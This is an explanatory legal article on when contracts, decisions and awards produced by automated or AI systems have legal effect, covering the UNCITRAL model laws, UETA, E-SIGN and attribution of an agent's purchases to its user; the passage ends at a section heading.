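# Legal recognition of AI outputs and whether law should require a human in the loop

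## Validity, attribution, liability and oversight as separate questions

Computers place orders, refuse loans, price insurance and issue tax bills without anyone reviewing the individual case. Much of the law that governs these acts developed around people who make a decision and then communicate it. The legal recognition of AI outputs concerns when a contract, decision or award produced by a machine has the same legal effect as if a person had made it. A related set of rules concerns the "human in the loop", a person who must act or approve before an automated output takes effect.

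Statutes on electronic transactions, which date from the 1990s onward, mostly favour automation by providing that an act should not be denied legal effect merely because no person took part in it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model commercial statutes, restates that position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Data-protection statutes, AI regulation and parts of public law, however, often require a person to be involved. The leading example is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. These two bodies of law conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly answer different questions.

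### Legal acts and how they fail

A legal act is something a person does to change a legal position. An offer proposes terms, and an acceptance completes the contract and binds the person who made the offer. An official decision, such as a tax assessment or a building permit, changes someone's legal position under a power that a statute gives to an authority.

Continental European lawyers have a general term for private legal acts, the juridical act. *Juridical Act* (Schmidt, 2012) describes its core as a declaration by one or more people who intend it to have a legal effect. A contract requires two such declarations, while a will or a notice of termination requires one. Common-law lawyers rarely use the general term and treat the same problems under contract law. The translation of the French Civil Code commissioned by the Ministère de la Justice calls juridical acts "manifestations of will".

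Machines make that word hard to apply. In the nineteenth century the German jurist Savigny held that a declaration binds because the person willed it, and that without the will it does not bind. His critics replied that commerce could not work that way, and based the binding force largely on what the other side could reasonably rely on. The German Civil Code took a middle position: a declaration made by mistake is valid, but the person who made it may undo it under certain conditions and then owes the other side damages. On Savigny's view, it seems doubtful that an order nobody at the firm knew about is binding, while on his critics' view, how the supplier could reasonably understand the message matters more.

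A legal act can fail in several ways. Clark's *Void Voidable And Unenforceable Agreements* defines a void agreement as one with no legal effect; the usual example is an agreement to commit a crime. A voidable contract binds one side but lets the other, such as the victim of a fraud, affirm or reject it. An unenforceable contract is valid, but nobody can sue on it or prove it in court, as can happen with a spoken agreement where a statute requires writing. Under the German code, in the English version that Smits reproduces, a voidable act that someone avoids counts as void from the beginning, so the practical difference between void and voidable acts is that someone can choose whether to avoid a voidable one. *Classes Of Contract As To Validity* warns that statutes and judgments often use "void" where the context shows that they mean "voidable".

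Whether an automated contract is void or voidable would matter a good deal. If a contract were void whenever no human took part, either side could walk away from it, including the firm that installed the machine, whereas only the party the rule protects could walk away from a voidable one. Different terms apply to official decisions and arbitral awards, which usually stand until a court or authority annuls them, quashes them or sets them aside.

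### Four questions

Four separate questions arise about any act that a machine performed and no person looked at.

1. Does the act count? This covers legal recognition, the acceptance that such an act can have legal effect, and validity, which turns on whether this particular act meets the conditions for a contract, a decision or an award.
2. Whose act is it? Lawyers call the answer attribution. The obvious candidates are the deployer, who uses the system for its own purposes, and the provider, who developed or supplied it.
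3. Who pays if it goes wrong? This is liability, the duty to bear the legal consequences.
4. Was it lawful to make it without a person?

People easily confuse these questions. Someone who learns that "the computer decided" may conclude at once that the decision is void, that it is attributable to no one and that somebody has broken the law, though none of these conclusions follows from the others.

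*Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) addresses these questions in separate principles. It is a non-binding proposal published by the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit body for law reform, and its examples show how the questions are distinct. In one example, an insurer's app assesses a health questionnaire and accepts the customer's proposal. The contract is attributed to the insurer. If the app malfunctioned, the insurer may try to undo the contract by proving an excusable mistake, for which it bears the burden of proof, but claiming a mistake does not deny that the acceptance was the insurer's own. In another example, a university delivers parcels by drone and a drone crashes. The crash involves no offer or decision whose validity could be disputed, yet the university bears the risk of the damage, and the manufacturer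 may also be liable if the drone was defective.

The relation between validity and the lawfulness of leaving people out is more contested. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's principles include duties to disclose automation, explain outcomes and offer human review, and in her scheme a breach of these duties leaves the act valid unless a statute provides otherwise. The German Civil Code has the opposite default, under which an act that violates a statutory prohibition is void unless the statute leads to a different conclusion. Neither default settles a particular case, so for each rule that requires a human, a lawyer has to work out whether the legislator meant to invalidate the act or only to penalise whoever left the human out, since a contract can be valid even when a party is fined.

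### Four cases

In Case 1, a manufacturer's purchasing system compares suppliers' offers and sends one supplier an acceptance that no employee sees. Has the manufacturer made a contract? If another company runs the system and rents it out as a service, is that company the buyer instead? If the system ordered ten times what the factory needs, must the manufacturer pay for all of it, and can it recover anything from the provider? Did any rule, such as a term in the manufacturer's framework agreement with the supplier, require a person's approval?

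Case 2, a loan refusal, follows one of Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's illustrations. An applicant fills in a questionnaire in a bank's app, a model assesses her creditworthiness, and the app tells her that the bank has refused. Bank staff get involved only when there are loan conditions to discuss. The meaning of "counting" is less clear here. The refusal leaves her without a contract, as she was before, so striking it down would not give her a loan. At most, it might oblige the bank to decide again. If the bank relied on a score from an outside agency, whose decision was it? Does anyone owe her compensation if the data were wrong and she lost a house as a result? Her strongest complaint may be that no person considered her application, which is a matter for data-protection law more than contract law.

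In case 3 a tax office's computer issues an assessment, a notice that fixes how much a taxpayer owes. Unlike a supplier who distrusts a firm's machines, the taxpayer cannot refuse to deal with the office. The power to assess comes from a statute, which may give that power to a named official. Is a notice that no official considered an assessment at all? If it is not, the deadline for objecting to it may never have started. Is the notice the official's act or the tax office's? Who bears the cost if the taxpayer pays too much, or pays an accountant to contest the error? Has the legislature allowed the office to issue assessments this way?

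In Case 4, an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties to a dispute appoint, signs an award that a language model wrote, without reading it. The signature is genuine. The case raises four questions: whether the document is an award, whether it is the arbitrator's, who compensates the losing party for the cost of a second arbitration, and whether the parties agreed to a person's judgment or only to a person's signature when they agreed to arbitrate.

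On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the sole arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that an AI tool had invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the issue was whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure that the parties chose, so the ruling does not make the use of AI in itself a ground for annulment.

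### Where the human stands

The phrase "a human in the loop" often refers to any human involvement, but the timing of that involvement matters a great deal.

A human who must approve an output before it takes effect is in the loop in the strict sense, because the output is only a draft until then. In case 1, an employee would have to confirm the order before it went out. This takes a person's time on every act, which is often what the firm automated to avoid.

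Staff who watch a system look for malfunctions or bias in its overall operation and can correct or stop it, but they do not approve individual acts. This is the ordinary form of human oversight, the wider duty to make such monitoring and intervention possible. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell argues that a duty to check every decision would remove the reason for automating, and she proposes matching the intensity of oversight to the risk. A business school that assigns classrooms by algorithm need only check occasionally. A consulting firm whose recruiting program learns from the performance of earlier recruits should check regularly, because the program may repeat the biases of past hiring.

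Human review on request starts only when the affected person asks for it. Her example is a ride platform that automatically disables the account of any driver who completes fewer than five rides in a week, and so dismisses the driver. A reviewer could learn that the phone was faulty or that the driver was on leave. Such review takes far less work than prior approval because most people never ask for it, but errors go uncorrected when people don't know they can ask. It also does little good when the decision is irreversible. If a platform closes an account and deletes everything in it, there may be nothing left to restore even if a reviewer later finds the mistake. She would therefore require a way to challenge irreversible decisions before they take effect.

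A system can be automated even if a person supervises it. UNCITRAL defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without the "necessary" review or intervention of a person, and its drafters included the word "necessary" so that the definition would still cover systems under human oversight. A person can also have a formal role in a process without contributing to it. The arbitrator in case 4 is involved before the act, as a strict rule would require, but adds nothing to it. Lawyers therefore also use the term "meaningful human involvement" to mean review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

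### Machines before AI

Courts dealt with unattended machines long before AI. The best-known English case is the Court of Appeal's *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (decided in 1970 and reported in 1971). In 1964 Mr Thornton drove up to a new automatic car park in London that had no attendant. A light turned from red to green and a machine issued a ticket, which stated in small print that it was subject to conditions displayed on the premises. One of those conditions, on a panel inside, excluded liability for injury to customers. Thornton was badly hurt when he came back for his car. The trial judge found him and the company equally at fault and awarded him about £3,637. The company appealed, relying on the ticket.

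Lord Denning reasoned that older cases about railway tickets assumed the customer could hand the ticket back to a clerk. He thought this was already a fiction because hardly anyone read the conditions, and that it could not apply to a machine: "He may protest to the machine, even swear at it." On his analysis, the owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready for use, and the customer accepts by putting in money or, in this case, by driving up to the light. The ticket came after the contract was made, so it could not change the terms. The other two judges did not decide exactly when the contract was made, so this analysis is Lord Denning's alone. All three dismissed the appeal because the company had not given Thornton fair notice of the condition.

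None of the judges doubted that there was a contract, or that the company was a party to it, although no employee had dealt with Thornton at the entrance. The human decision came earlier, when the company set up the machine on certain terms. German lawyers eventually reached a similar position. In the first half of the twentieth century, some of them argued that a passenger who boards public transport where nobody checks admission enters a "factual contract", which needs no declaration of will. Schmidt recounts that the theory appeared in a few decisions of the Federal Supreme Court before its critics prevailed, and lawyers now treat the passenger's conduct as a tacit declaration.

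By the 1990s, both sides of a transaction could use machines. Under electronic data interchange (EDI), a buyer's computer sent orders directly to a supplier's computer, often under a framework agreement the two firms had made beforehand. UNCITRAL drafted its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce with this practice in mind, and its later work also covered customers ordering through websites. In such arrangements, people set the terms, or the rules for reaching them, and the computers applied them.

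A deterministic system, such as a program that reorders paper whenever stock falls below fifty boxes, always produces the same output from the same input. Many AI systems are non-deterministic. They produce outputs within a range of probabilities, so nobody can be sure in advance what they will do in a given case. One product may combine both kinds of component. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin places the parking machine near one end of a scale that runs through airline pricing and algorithmic share trading to autonomous AI agents. In the firm's view, a seller who chose a deterministic pricing program can still be said to intend a price he has never seen, and serious doubt begins when an AI sets the terms by its own "judgement". But deterministic systems can also surprise their users, through programming errors or transmission faults.

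## Why a contract is not invalid for want of a human

When computers began to trade with each other, a party that regretted a deal could argue that there was no contract because no person had expressed an intention to be bound. Legislators responded with a non-discrimination rule, under which nobody may deny an act legal effect solely because it was electronic or automated. Five texts since 1996 contain a version of this rule. The earliest mostly covers messages that are not on paper, while the latest directly addresses the absence of a person.

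### From missing paper to missing people

Article 11 of the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce allows parties to express an offer or an acceptance in a "data message", which covers anything from a telex to an EDI order. A court may not refuse to recognise a contract solely because the parties used one. The article does not mention machines that act alone. In the accompanying guide, however, UNCITRAL (1999) attributed the uncertainty about electronic contracts both to the lack of a paper document and to the fact that computers sometimes generated the offer and the acceptance "without immediate human intervention", which raised doubts about whether the parties had expressed any intent. UNCITRAL also warned against reading the Model Law as giving computers legal rights and obligations.

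The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute for American states to enact, explicitly covers contracts made by machines. It calls a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual an "electronic agent". Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. The section also covers a person who deals with a machine, such as a customer who orders from an online bookshop whose computer confirms the sale. According to the drafters' comment, section 14 defeats any claim that a lack of human intent at the time of formation prevents a contract. The drafters left the terms of the contract and the law of mistake to the ordinary rules. Massachusetts enacted the wording almost unchanged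 in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*.

In 2000 the United States Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, which covers electronic signatures and records in interstate and foreign commerce. Its provision on electronic agents, 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), returns to the negative wording of the 1996 text. A contract may not be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, so long as their action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

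The Electronic Communications Convention, a United Nations treaty on international contracts, followed in 2005. Its Article 12 covers contracts between a person and an automated message system, or between two such systems. Such a contract is not invalid or unenforceable merely because no natural person (a human being rather than a company) reviewed or intervened in each of the system's actions or the resulting contract.

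Kern and UNCITRAL differ on how much was left to add in 2024. In *From Code to Consent*, Kern argues that the earlier texts presuppose a person who defined in advance what the system would do, and so do not adequately cover AI systems that act autonomously. UNCITRAL presents the 2024 rule as refining and expanding Article 12, and considers the 2005 definition of an automated message system still apt. UNCITRAL's view seems closer to the wording, since Article 12 covers dealings between two machines and does not require either to be predictable. But Kern points out that the explanatory note to the Convention treated autonomous systems as a possibility "at least in theory", so it is hard to be sure how far the drafters meant to go.

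The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting began with a 2018 proposal by the Czech government that UNCITRAL's secretariat monitor legal developments on AI and smart contracts. Smart contracts are computer programs that can perform some or all of a contract automatically. By 2020 the secretariat had identified AI in the negotiation, formation and performance of contracts as a topic for legislation. The working group on electronic commerce began work on it in 2022, first collecting the provisions in older texts that already applied and then looking for gaps. It drafted a set of principles, and in October 2023 it asked the secretariat to turn them into model legislation.

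UNCITRAL adopted the model law on automated contracting by consensus on 11 July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) described it as the first legislative text from UNCITRAL's exploratory work on the digital economy. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote on 4 December, recommends that all States give the text favourable consideration. Like the 1996 text, the model law is a template with no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

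### Article 5, phrase by phrase

The non-discrimination rule is in Article 5. Its first paragraph is a single sentence, which is easier to follow in pieces.

The provision covers "a contract formed using an automated system". Under Article 1, the system may be deterministic or non-deterministic, which is how UNCITRAL included AI in the definition without using the term. The contract may be formed through a machine's interaction with a person or with another machine. The system need not belong to either party, so the provision also covers an order that a firm places through a platform's software.

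Under UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a contract formed by an automated system "shall not be denied validity or enforceability" merely because no human was involved. The rule removes only that objection, so the contract must still meet every other legal requirement. UNCITRAL had already made this point about its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, whose general rule does not establish that any particular message is legally valid. The 2024 law does not define enforceability, which may mean different things in different legal systems.

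The rule forbids treating a contract as invalid on the ground that nobody "reviewed or intervened" in any of the steps that led to it. Formation includes the negotiations, so machines may do everything from the first inquiry to the acceptance. The 2005 wording referred to each individual action, which could suggest that a person had reviewed some of them. The newer wording leaves less room for that reading.

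Paragraph 3 extends the rule from whole contracts to single actions taken in forming or performing a contract. UNCITRAL's examples are rejecting a claim under an insurance contract and choosing the delivery place, date or quantity under a contract of sale. For these actions, the protection covers "legal effect" as well as validity and enforceability, presumably because a notice can change the parties' positions even when it contains nothing to enforce.

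Paragraph 2 applies the same rule to contracts that an automated system performs, whether or not it also formed them. Some delegates thought this would be useful for smart contracts, where people may agree the terms and leave performance to code. Others, from legal systems where nobody doubts that a machine may perform a contract, feared that an express rule would imply that such contracts were invalid without it. As a compromise, UNCITRAL put the paragraph in square brackets to make it optional. A State that omits it loses fairly little, since paragraph 3 still protects the individual acts of performance.

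The drafters also avoided suggesting that an automated system has a will of its own and can decide things. Article 5 therefore refers to an "action" and never to a "decision", and the Model Law does not use the word "autonomous". In UNCITRAL's account, the system generates the outcome of a decision-making process that someone else, the decision maker, has deployed. The wording has a legal purpose, because if the system had decided to buy, one would have to ask whether the buyer had decided anything, and people could again argue that the buyer's will was missing.

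### What "sole ground" leaves open

A contract made by programs can still fail for any reason that would defeat one made by people. If two purchasing programs agree on a sale of goods that the law prohibits, the contract is as illegal as it would be between two managers. If one program offers a thousand units and the other accepts twelve hundred, whether there is an agreement depends on the ordinary rules.

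A party may also not have consented to automation. The 2024 Model Law does not require anyone to use an automated system, or a particular method in one, to form or perform a contract (Article 4). A supplier may therefore insist on dealing with people. UETA similarly applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court may infer that agreement from the circumstances.

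According to Kern, States such as Argentina, Chile and Russia still require international sales contracts to be in writing, and she concludes that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration where that requirement applies. Her conclusion seems too broad, because the requirement concerns the form of the declaration and would also invalidate an employee's spoken acceptance. Article 6 of the 1996 Model Law addresses the separate question of whether an electronic message counts as writing.

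A contract clause that requires human approval is the hardest case. Suppose a framework agreement provides that no order above €50,000 takes effect until a manager confirms it, and the buyer's system sends an order for €80,000 that no manager has seen. The objection that no manager confirmed the order is very similar to the one that Article 5 forbids. But UNCITRAL gives a contractual requirement of human involvement as an example of another ground, on which a court may still deny the order effect. The lack of confirmation defeats the supplier's claim only because the parties agreed to require it. Article 2(2) similarly preserves statutes that restrict automation.

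A firm also cannot satisfy such a clause with better software. The 1996 Model Law uses functional equivalence, which means identifying the purpose of a paper requirement and setting out when an electronic message fulfils it. For example, a data message counts as writing if people can retrieve the information and use it later. The 2024 Model Law has no equivalent rules for human involvement. UNCITRAL did not try to identify the functions of human-centred legal requirements or prescribe how an automated system might meet them. So where a valid rule or clause requires a person, the 2024 Model Law provides no basis for substituting an automated check.

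### Contracts written in code

Article 6 deals with two related doubts. The first is whether a contract can exist if its terms are in computer code, which most people cannot read. Under paragraph 1, the use of code alone is no reason to deny the contract validity or enforceability.

Much of the code that people call a smart contract falls outside paragraph 1 because it only carries out a contract whose terms are set out elsewhere. For example, two firms might sign an agreement in English and use a program to release payment when the goods arrive. The English text is the contract, and the program is a means of performing it. Paragraph 1 matters when some or all of the terms exist only as code. Even then, a court applies the ordinary rules of evidence and interpretation to decide what those terms are, so it may well need an expert to explain them.

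The second doubt concerns terms that change. A contract may set its price from a market feed that updates every second, so nobody could have written down the figure in advance. Under paragraph 2, this alone does not invalidate the contract. Paragraph 3 covers data that triggers an action without becoming a term, such as a market price that causes a program to send an offer when it falls below a threshold. A price term may still be too uncertain to enforce if the parties named no usable source for the price, and the law on unfair trade practices continues to apply.

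### Where the rule applies

In October 2026, UNCITRAL listed legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 Model Law in 88 States and 171 jurisdictions. The jurisdictions include 49 of the 50 American states, all through UETA. New York is the exception, although E-SIGN applies to interstate and foreign commerce there too. The count only loosely measures how widely the rule that a contract is not invalid for want of a human applies, because the 1996 text concerns electronic messages in general and States may depart from it.

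The Convention had 21 parties on 1 September 2026, according to UNCITRAL (2026). They include Singapore, the Philippines and Russia, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or any member of the European Union. Its influence is wider than its membership suggests, since by 2024 more than 30 States had enacted its substantive provisions in domestic law.

There is no public record of a State having enacted the 2024 Model Law by late 2026. UNCITRAL's overview has no column for it, so the overview doesn't show whether any State has, but Kern also found no national adoption to study. The likeliest route may be indirect, through a model law the Commonwealth adopted in September 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, that law is meant to help member states take up the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the 2024 Model Law. Canada, a Commonwealth member, has adopted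 none of UNCITRAL's electronic-commerce texts since the first.

Where no statute contains the rule, courts have to reach the result through general contract law. Kern reports that the prevailing opinion in Germany treats an AI system as its user's tool and holds the user to what the other side could reasonably understand. The result is much the same, but less certain until the courts confirm it. This difference can matter in cross-border contracts. Under Article 10(2) of the European Union's Rome I Regulation, which determines the law that governs a contract, a party may in some circumstances rely on the law of its own country to show that it did not consent. A contract that is valid under the buyer's law may therefore be open to challenge under the seller's.

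All these texts have limits. UETA excludes wills, codicils (amendments to wills) and trusts created by a will. It also excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American states' shared body of commercial law, including the parts on cheques, bank transfers and investment securities, but it covers sales and leases of goods. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained that a will is usually the act of one person, while the Act deals with transactions between two or more people. Anyone who wants a court to accept a machine-made will therefore cannot rely on UETA, though the exclusion does not itself forbid such a will. A task force had also considered excluding other trusts, powers of attorney and real estate, but the drafting committee found those exclusions unwarranted.

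E-SIGN excludes wills too, along with court orders, family matters such as adoption and divorce, and certain important notices, such as those of eviction or the cancellation of health insurance. The Convention excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes. Under the 1996 Model Law, each State may choose which acts to exclude from Article 11. UNCITRAL had in mind formalities such as notarisation, which may warn people that a step is risky.

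The 2024 Model Law covers every type of contract, including consumer contracts, but it covers only contracts. It therefore does not settle whether the tax assessment in case 3 or the arbitral award in case 4 is valid. An automated system may start a dispute-resolution process that the contract provides for, but UNCITRAL did not intend the text to cover the whole process that follows.

### South Africa's exception

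South Africa is on UNCITRAL's list for the 1996 Model Law, but its Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 departs from the usual rule by giving more protection to a party that deals with an electronic agent. Under section 20 (numbered 30 in a summary by the law firm ITLawCo), the law presumes that an agreement binds a company that uses an electronic agent, even if nobody reviewed what the agent did. The terms bind the other party only if a natural person on that side could have reviewed them before the agreement was formed.

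The requirement is an opportunity to review, so a customer who ignores the terms on the screen cannot rely on it. It resembles the rule that helped Mr Thornton, under which the car park could not hold him to a condition he had no fair chance to see. In his case, though, the hidden condition was the only part of the contract that did not bind him.

The section is harder to apply when both sides use machines, because each firm is both using an electronic agent and dealing with one. On a literal reading, each can say that the terms do not bind it unless one of its own people could have reviewed them in time. If the two systems settled a price and a delivery date in half a second, it is doubtful that anyone could. ITLawCo's view that the framework applies "seamlessly" to today's AI agents seems too confident here. A firm could perhaps answer that its staff were able to review the limits within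 which the system would bargain, but those limits are not the same as the terms the system agreed to.

Other legislatures have avoided this difficulty. Under section 33 of another national statute, reproduced by ICT Policy Africa, an automated contract still has legal effect even if no natural person reviewed the systems' actions or the resulting contract, whichever side used the machine.

### Systems that negotiate

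The main objection is that the rule was written when machines were much simpler. In UETA's own example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when it receives information within "pre-programmed parameters", and the supplier's computer confirms under its own parameters, so people at both firms had decided in advance what should happen. A language model that bargains over price, warranty and delivery may agree to terms that nobody at the firm had considered. Even if a missing human makes no difference to the parts order, the objection goes, we can infer little from that about the language model's contract.

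The 1999 drafters assumed a program that could act only within its preset instructions, but they thought it conceivable that agents would one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They were predicting what courts might do and gave no argument that courts should do it.

UNCITRAL gives a fuller reply in its guide to the 2024 text. It concedes that treating automated contracting simply as electronic contracting with fewer people risks overlooking real obstacles, particularly with AI systems that carry out complex tasks. It also acknowledges that firms were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and under frameworks agreed beforehand. But it expected AI to take on negotiation and more sophisticated terms, and wrote the definition to include systems whose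 output nobody can predict. It keeps one rule because the alternative would be two bodies of contract law, with different requirements depending on whether a person took part. UNCITRAL assumes that existing law can deal with surprising results from unpredictable systems, and it offers Article 8 as an optional supplement.

That last step is an assumption, and the guide does not show that, for example, the law of mistake works well for a model nobody can fully explain. Still, the case for a single rule on validity is fairly strong. A supplier who receives an order usually cannot tell whether a simple script or a learning system produced it, or whether a clerk looked at it first. If validity depended on this, the supplier would have to investigate the buyer's software before shipping. Kern considers a milder version, in which legislators would separate low-risk rule-based tools from high-risk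 autonomous ones. She rejects it, partly because AI regulation already addresses some of the risk and partly because businesses can judge where to use such systems. Her second reason is stronger for large firms than for small ones, which she admits may struggle to negotiate protective terms.

### The purchasing system in case 1

The manufacturer's system sent the acceptance without any employee seeing it. Under the 2024 Model Law, the acceptance is an action in connection with the formation of a contract, so Article 5(3) protects it and Article 5(1) protects the resulting contract. UETA leads to the same result if the parties had agreed to deal electronically, which an exchange of electronic offers would normally show. There is a contract if the offer was definite, the acceptance matched it and there was no other defect.

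The rule applies to both parties. If the price of the parts rises the next day, the supplier cannot escape the contract by proving that nobody at the manufacturer read its offer, and neither can the manufacturer if the price falls.

The result would probably be the same under South African law if the supplier's staff wrote the offer, since they could then review the terms before the system accepted. This is less certain if the supplier also used a program and the two systems changed the terms during negotiation.

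A requirement of human approval could change the outcome, depending on its source. If the framework agreement makes a manager's confirmation a condition of every large order, the supplier knew of the condition and cannot rely on Article 5 to avoid it. If the requirement appears only in the manufacturer's internal purchasing policy, the supplier never agreed to it, and breaching the policy does not by itself make the contract invalid. Firms that trade across borders, or in a State without an express rule, can reduce the uncertainty by writing the 2024 Model Law into their framework agreement, as Kern recommends.

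## Whose act it is: attribution to the person who uses the system

The non-discrimination rule protects the order in case 1 from the objection that nobody looked at it, but it doesn't identify the buyer. The rules on attribution do that. If the order belonged to the company that wrote the software, or to nobody, the supplier would have an acceptance but no customer to bill.

### What attribution decides

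Suppose a supplier receives an order for 500 valves in a manufacturer's name, and the manufacturer refuses to pay. If the manufacturer says a fraudster sent the order using stolen credentials, the dispute is about authentication, which means checking who sent a message. If it admits that its purchasing system sent the order but argues that the system, not the firm, bought the valves, the dispute is about attribution. If it accepts that the order was its own but argues that it owes nothing because the valves were defective, the dispute is about the legal consequences of the act, including liability.

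The word "attribution" has changed meaning between statutes. In the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, it mostly means connecting a message to one person rather than another, such as an impostor. In the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL uses it to mean connecting an output to a person rather than to the system. Article 7(4) leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law, although UNCITRAL accepts that deciding whose act it was will usually be a first step in deciding who is liable.

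### From the programmer to the user

As between the originator and the recipient, Article 13 of the 1996 text attributes a message to the originator if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically".

Most of the article deals with messages sent by impostors. A recipient may treat a message as the originator's if the recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the originator had agreed to. It may also do so if the real sender obtained the originator's credentials through a relationship with the originator, for example when an employee uses a manager's password. If the originator gives notice that the message is not its own, the recipient can no longer rely on the message once it has had a reasonable time to react. In just-in-time supply, that includes time to adjust the production chain. In the password example, the recipient also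 loses protection if it should have known that the message was not the originator's. But a recipient that correctly applied an agreed procedure might be able to rely on a message even if it knew the message was not the originator's. According to the United Nations guide, the drafters accepted this risk to keep agreed procedures reliable.

The guide says Article 13 is not meant to assign responsibility, yet these rules decide who bears the loss from a forged order. In a May 2026 note on consolidating its texts, UNCITRAL (2026) suggested that this might explain why States have not widely enacted paragraphs 3 to 6.

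The line on automation works well for a manufacturer that wrote its own purchasing program or paid someone to write it, but less well for one that rents a standard product that a software company wrote for thousands of customers. A court could perhaps treat the manufacturer's choice of settings as programming, but that stretches the usual meaning of the word.

Under section 9 of UETA, the American uniform act, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The test is close to circular on its own, but the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gave three examples of purchase orders that are attributable to a person: one that she signs by typing her name in an email, one on which her authorised employee types her name, and one that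 her computer issues when stock reaches a set level. The evidence need not include a signature. The line at the top of a fax that identifies the sending machine may be enough, though evidence of forgery can rebut it.

According to the drafters, section 9 ensures that nobody attributes a record to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". This wording caused little difficulty when one firm did both. When a software company programs the system and a manufacturer operates it, the phrase describes both companies. The section does not choose between them, because it leaves the existing law of attribution unchanged. Its second paragraph treats the record's effect as a separate question, which depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law.

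The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) makes attribution a condition of recognition, but its subsection on electronic agents contains no test for when an action is "legally attributable". A state that has enacted the official version of UETA may apply that act in place of E-SIGN's general rules, and attribution then depends on section 9 of UETA and, through it, on the rest of state law. New York has not enacted UETA, so a court there would have to start from the state's own contract and agency law.

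E-SIGN therefore leaves open whether a rented system's actions are attributable to its user or its provider, and whether an action outside the user's instructions is attributable to the user at all. A contract that fails the attribution condition is not necessarily void, but the party relying on it loses this federal protection and has to establish the contract under ordinary law.

Article 7(1) of the 2024 Model Law attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. That procedure may be in a framework contract or in the rules of a platform that both sides have accepted, and it can cover an offer that a system sent before any contract of sale existed. If there is no such procedure, paragraph 2 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", meaning the purpose of carrying out the particular action, such as placing a specific order.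 The user need not know what the system did at each step, and a court need not determine what the user was thinking.

UNCITRAL changed the test because the older texts assumed that a party programmed or operated its own system, or had someone do so on its behalf. Parties now use systems that third parties run, and they have little control over the programming. Under Article 7, the manufacturer in case 1, not the software company, is the buyer, even if the manufacturer rents the system. The manufacturer may still have a claim against the software company, but the Model Law does not govern that relationship.

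The bank in case 2 can be treated similarly. Article 7 arguably covers the refusal of a loan application, since formation includes negotiations, and the bank uses the app to answer applicants. The refusal is still the bank's even if an outside agency's score determined it. The score may raise a different question under data-protection law.

Article 7 may eventually apply beyond contracts. In the same May 2026 note, UNCITRAL raised the possibility of replacing the 1996 line on automated systems with the 2024 rule and using that rule as a default for messages that automated systems generate in commerce and trade-related services. These services can include dealings with customs authorities, but a general tax assessment like the one in case 3 would probably still fall outside the rule.

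### Who uses a shopping agent?

The phrase "the person who uses the system" is easy to apply to a firm with a purchasing program, but harder to apply when several businesses are involved in one purchase. Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy running shoes in her size for no more than €120. A model company supplies the agent and runs it on its own servers. The agent finds a pair from a small shop on an online platform and orders them through the shopper's account.

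If the shopper and the shop have both accepted platform rules that attribute every order from an account to the account holder, the shopper is the buyer under paragraph 1. Without such rules, the buyer is the person who, judged objectively, has the strongest link to the order. UNCITRAL lists five factors that may be relevant, and the table applies them to this purchase.

| Factor | Shopper | Model company | Platform |
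|---|---|---|---|
| Who deploys the system | Sets the agent to work on this purchase | Offers the agent to the public | Deploys its own checkout, but not the agent |
| Control over the system's parameters and the action | Chooses the product, size and price limit | Determines how the agent searches and when it asks for confirmation | Determines which shoes are listed and how checkout works |
| Benefit or value from the action | Gets the shoes | Gets a subscription or a fee | Gets a commission |
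| Nature and purpose of the contract | Wants one pair for her own use | Has no use for the shoes | Brings buyers and shops together |
| Trade usages and past practice | Has paid for earlier orders from the account | Has never bought from the shop | Has treated the account holder as the buyer |

Control is the only factor that could count against attributing the order to the shopper. The model company has far more influence over how the agent works, which she may not understand at all, but she decides whether to have it buy shoes. The other factors also favour treating her as the user, so the order is her act. UNCITRAL does not assign weights to the factors, however, and a court that put more emphasis on technical control would find the case closer.

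The answer could change with the business model. If the model company bought the shoes with its own money and resold them to her, the company would be the one using the agent, and the shop's contract would be with the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature passes the customer's payment details and shipping address to the outside merchant, which seems closer to the original example.

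Attribution also has to be decided separately for each action. The automated message confirming the sale is probably the shop's act, because the shop uses the platform's checkout to sell, even though the shopper started the process. If the model company had configured the agent to enrol every customer in a paid membership that none of them requested, the company would have a much stronger link to the enrolment than to the shoe order. If the agent simply picks an odd pair of shoes, the order can still be attributed to the shopper, because an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution to the user.

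A person may use the system on someone else's behalf. If an employee uses it to order safety shoes for her firm, Article 7 attributes the order to her, and ordinary agency law determines whether it binds the firm.

### Tool, agent or person

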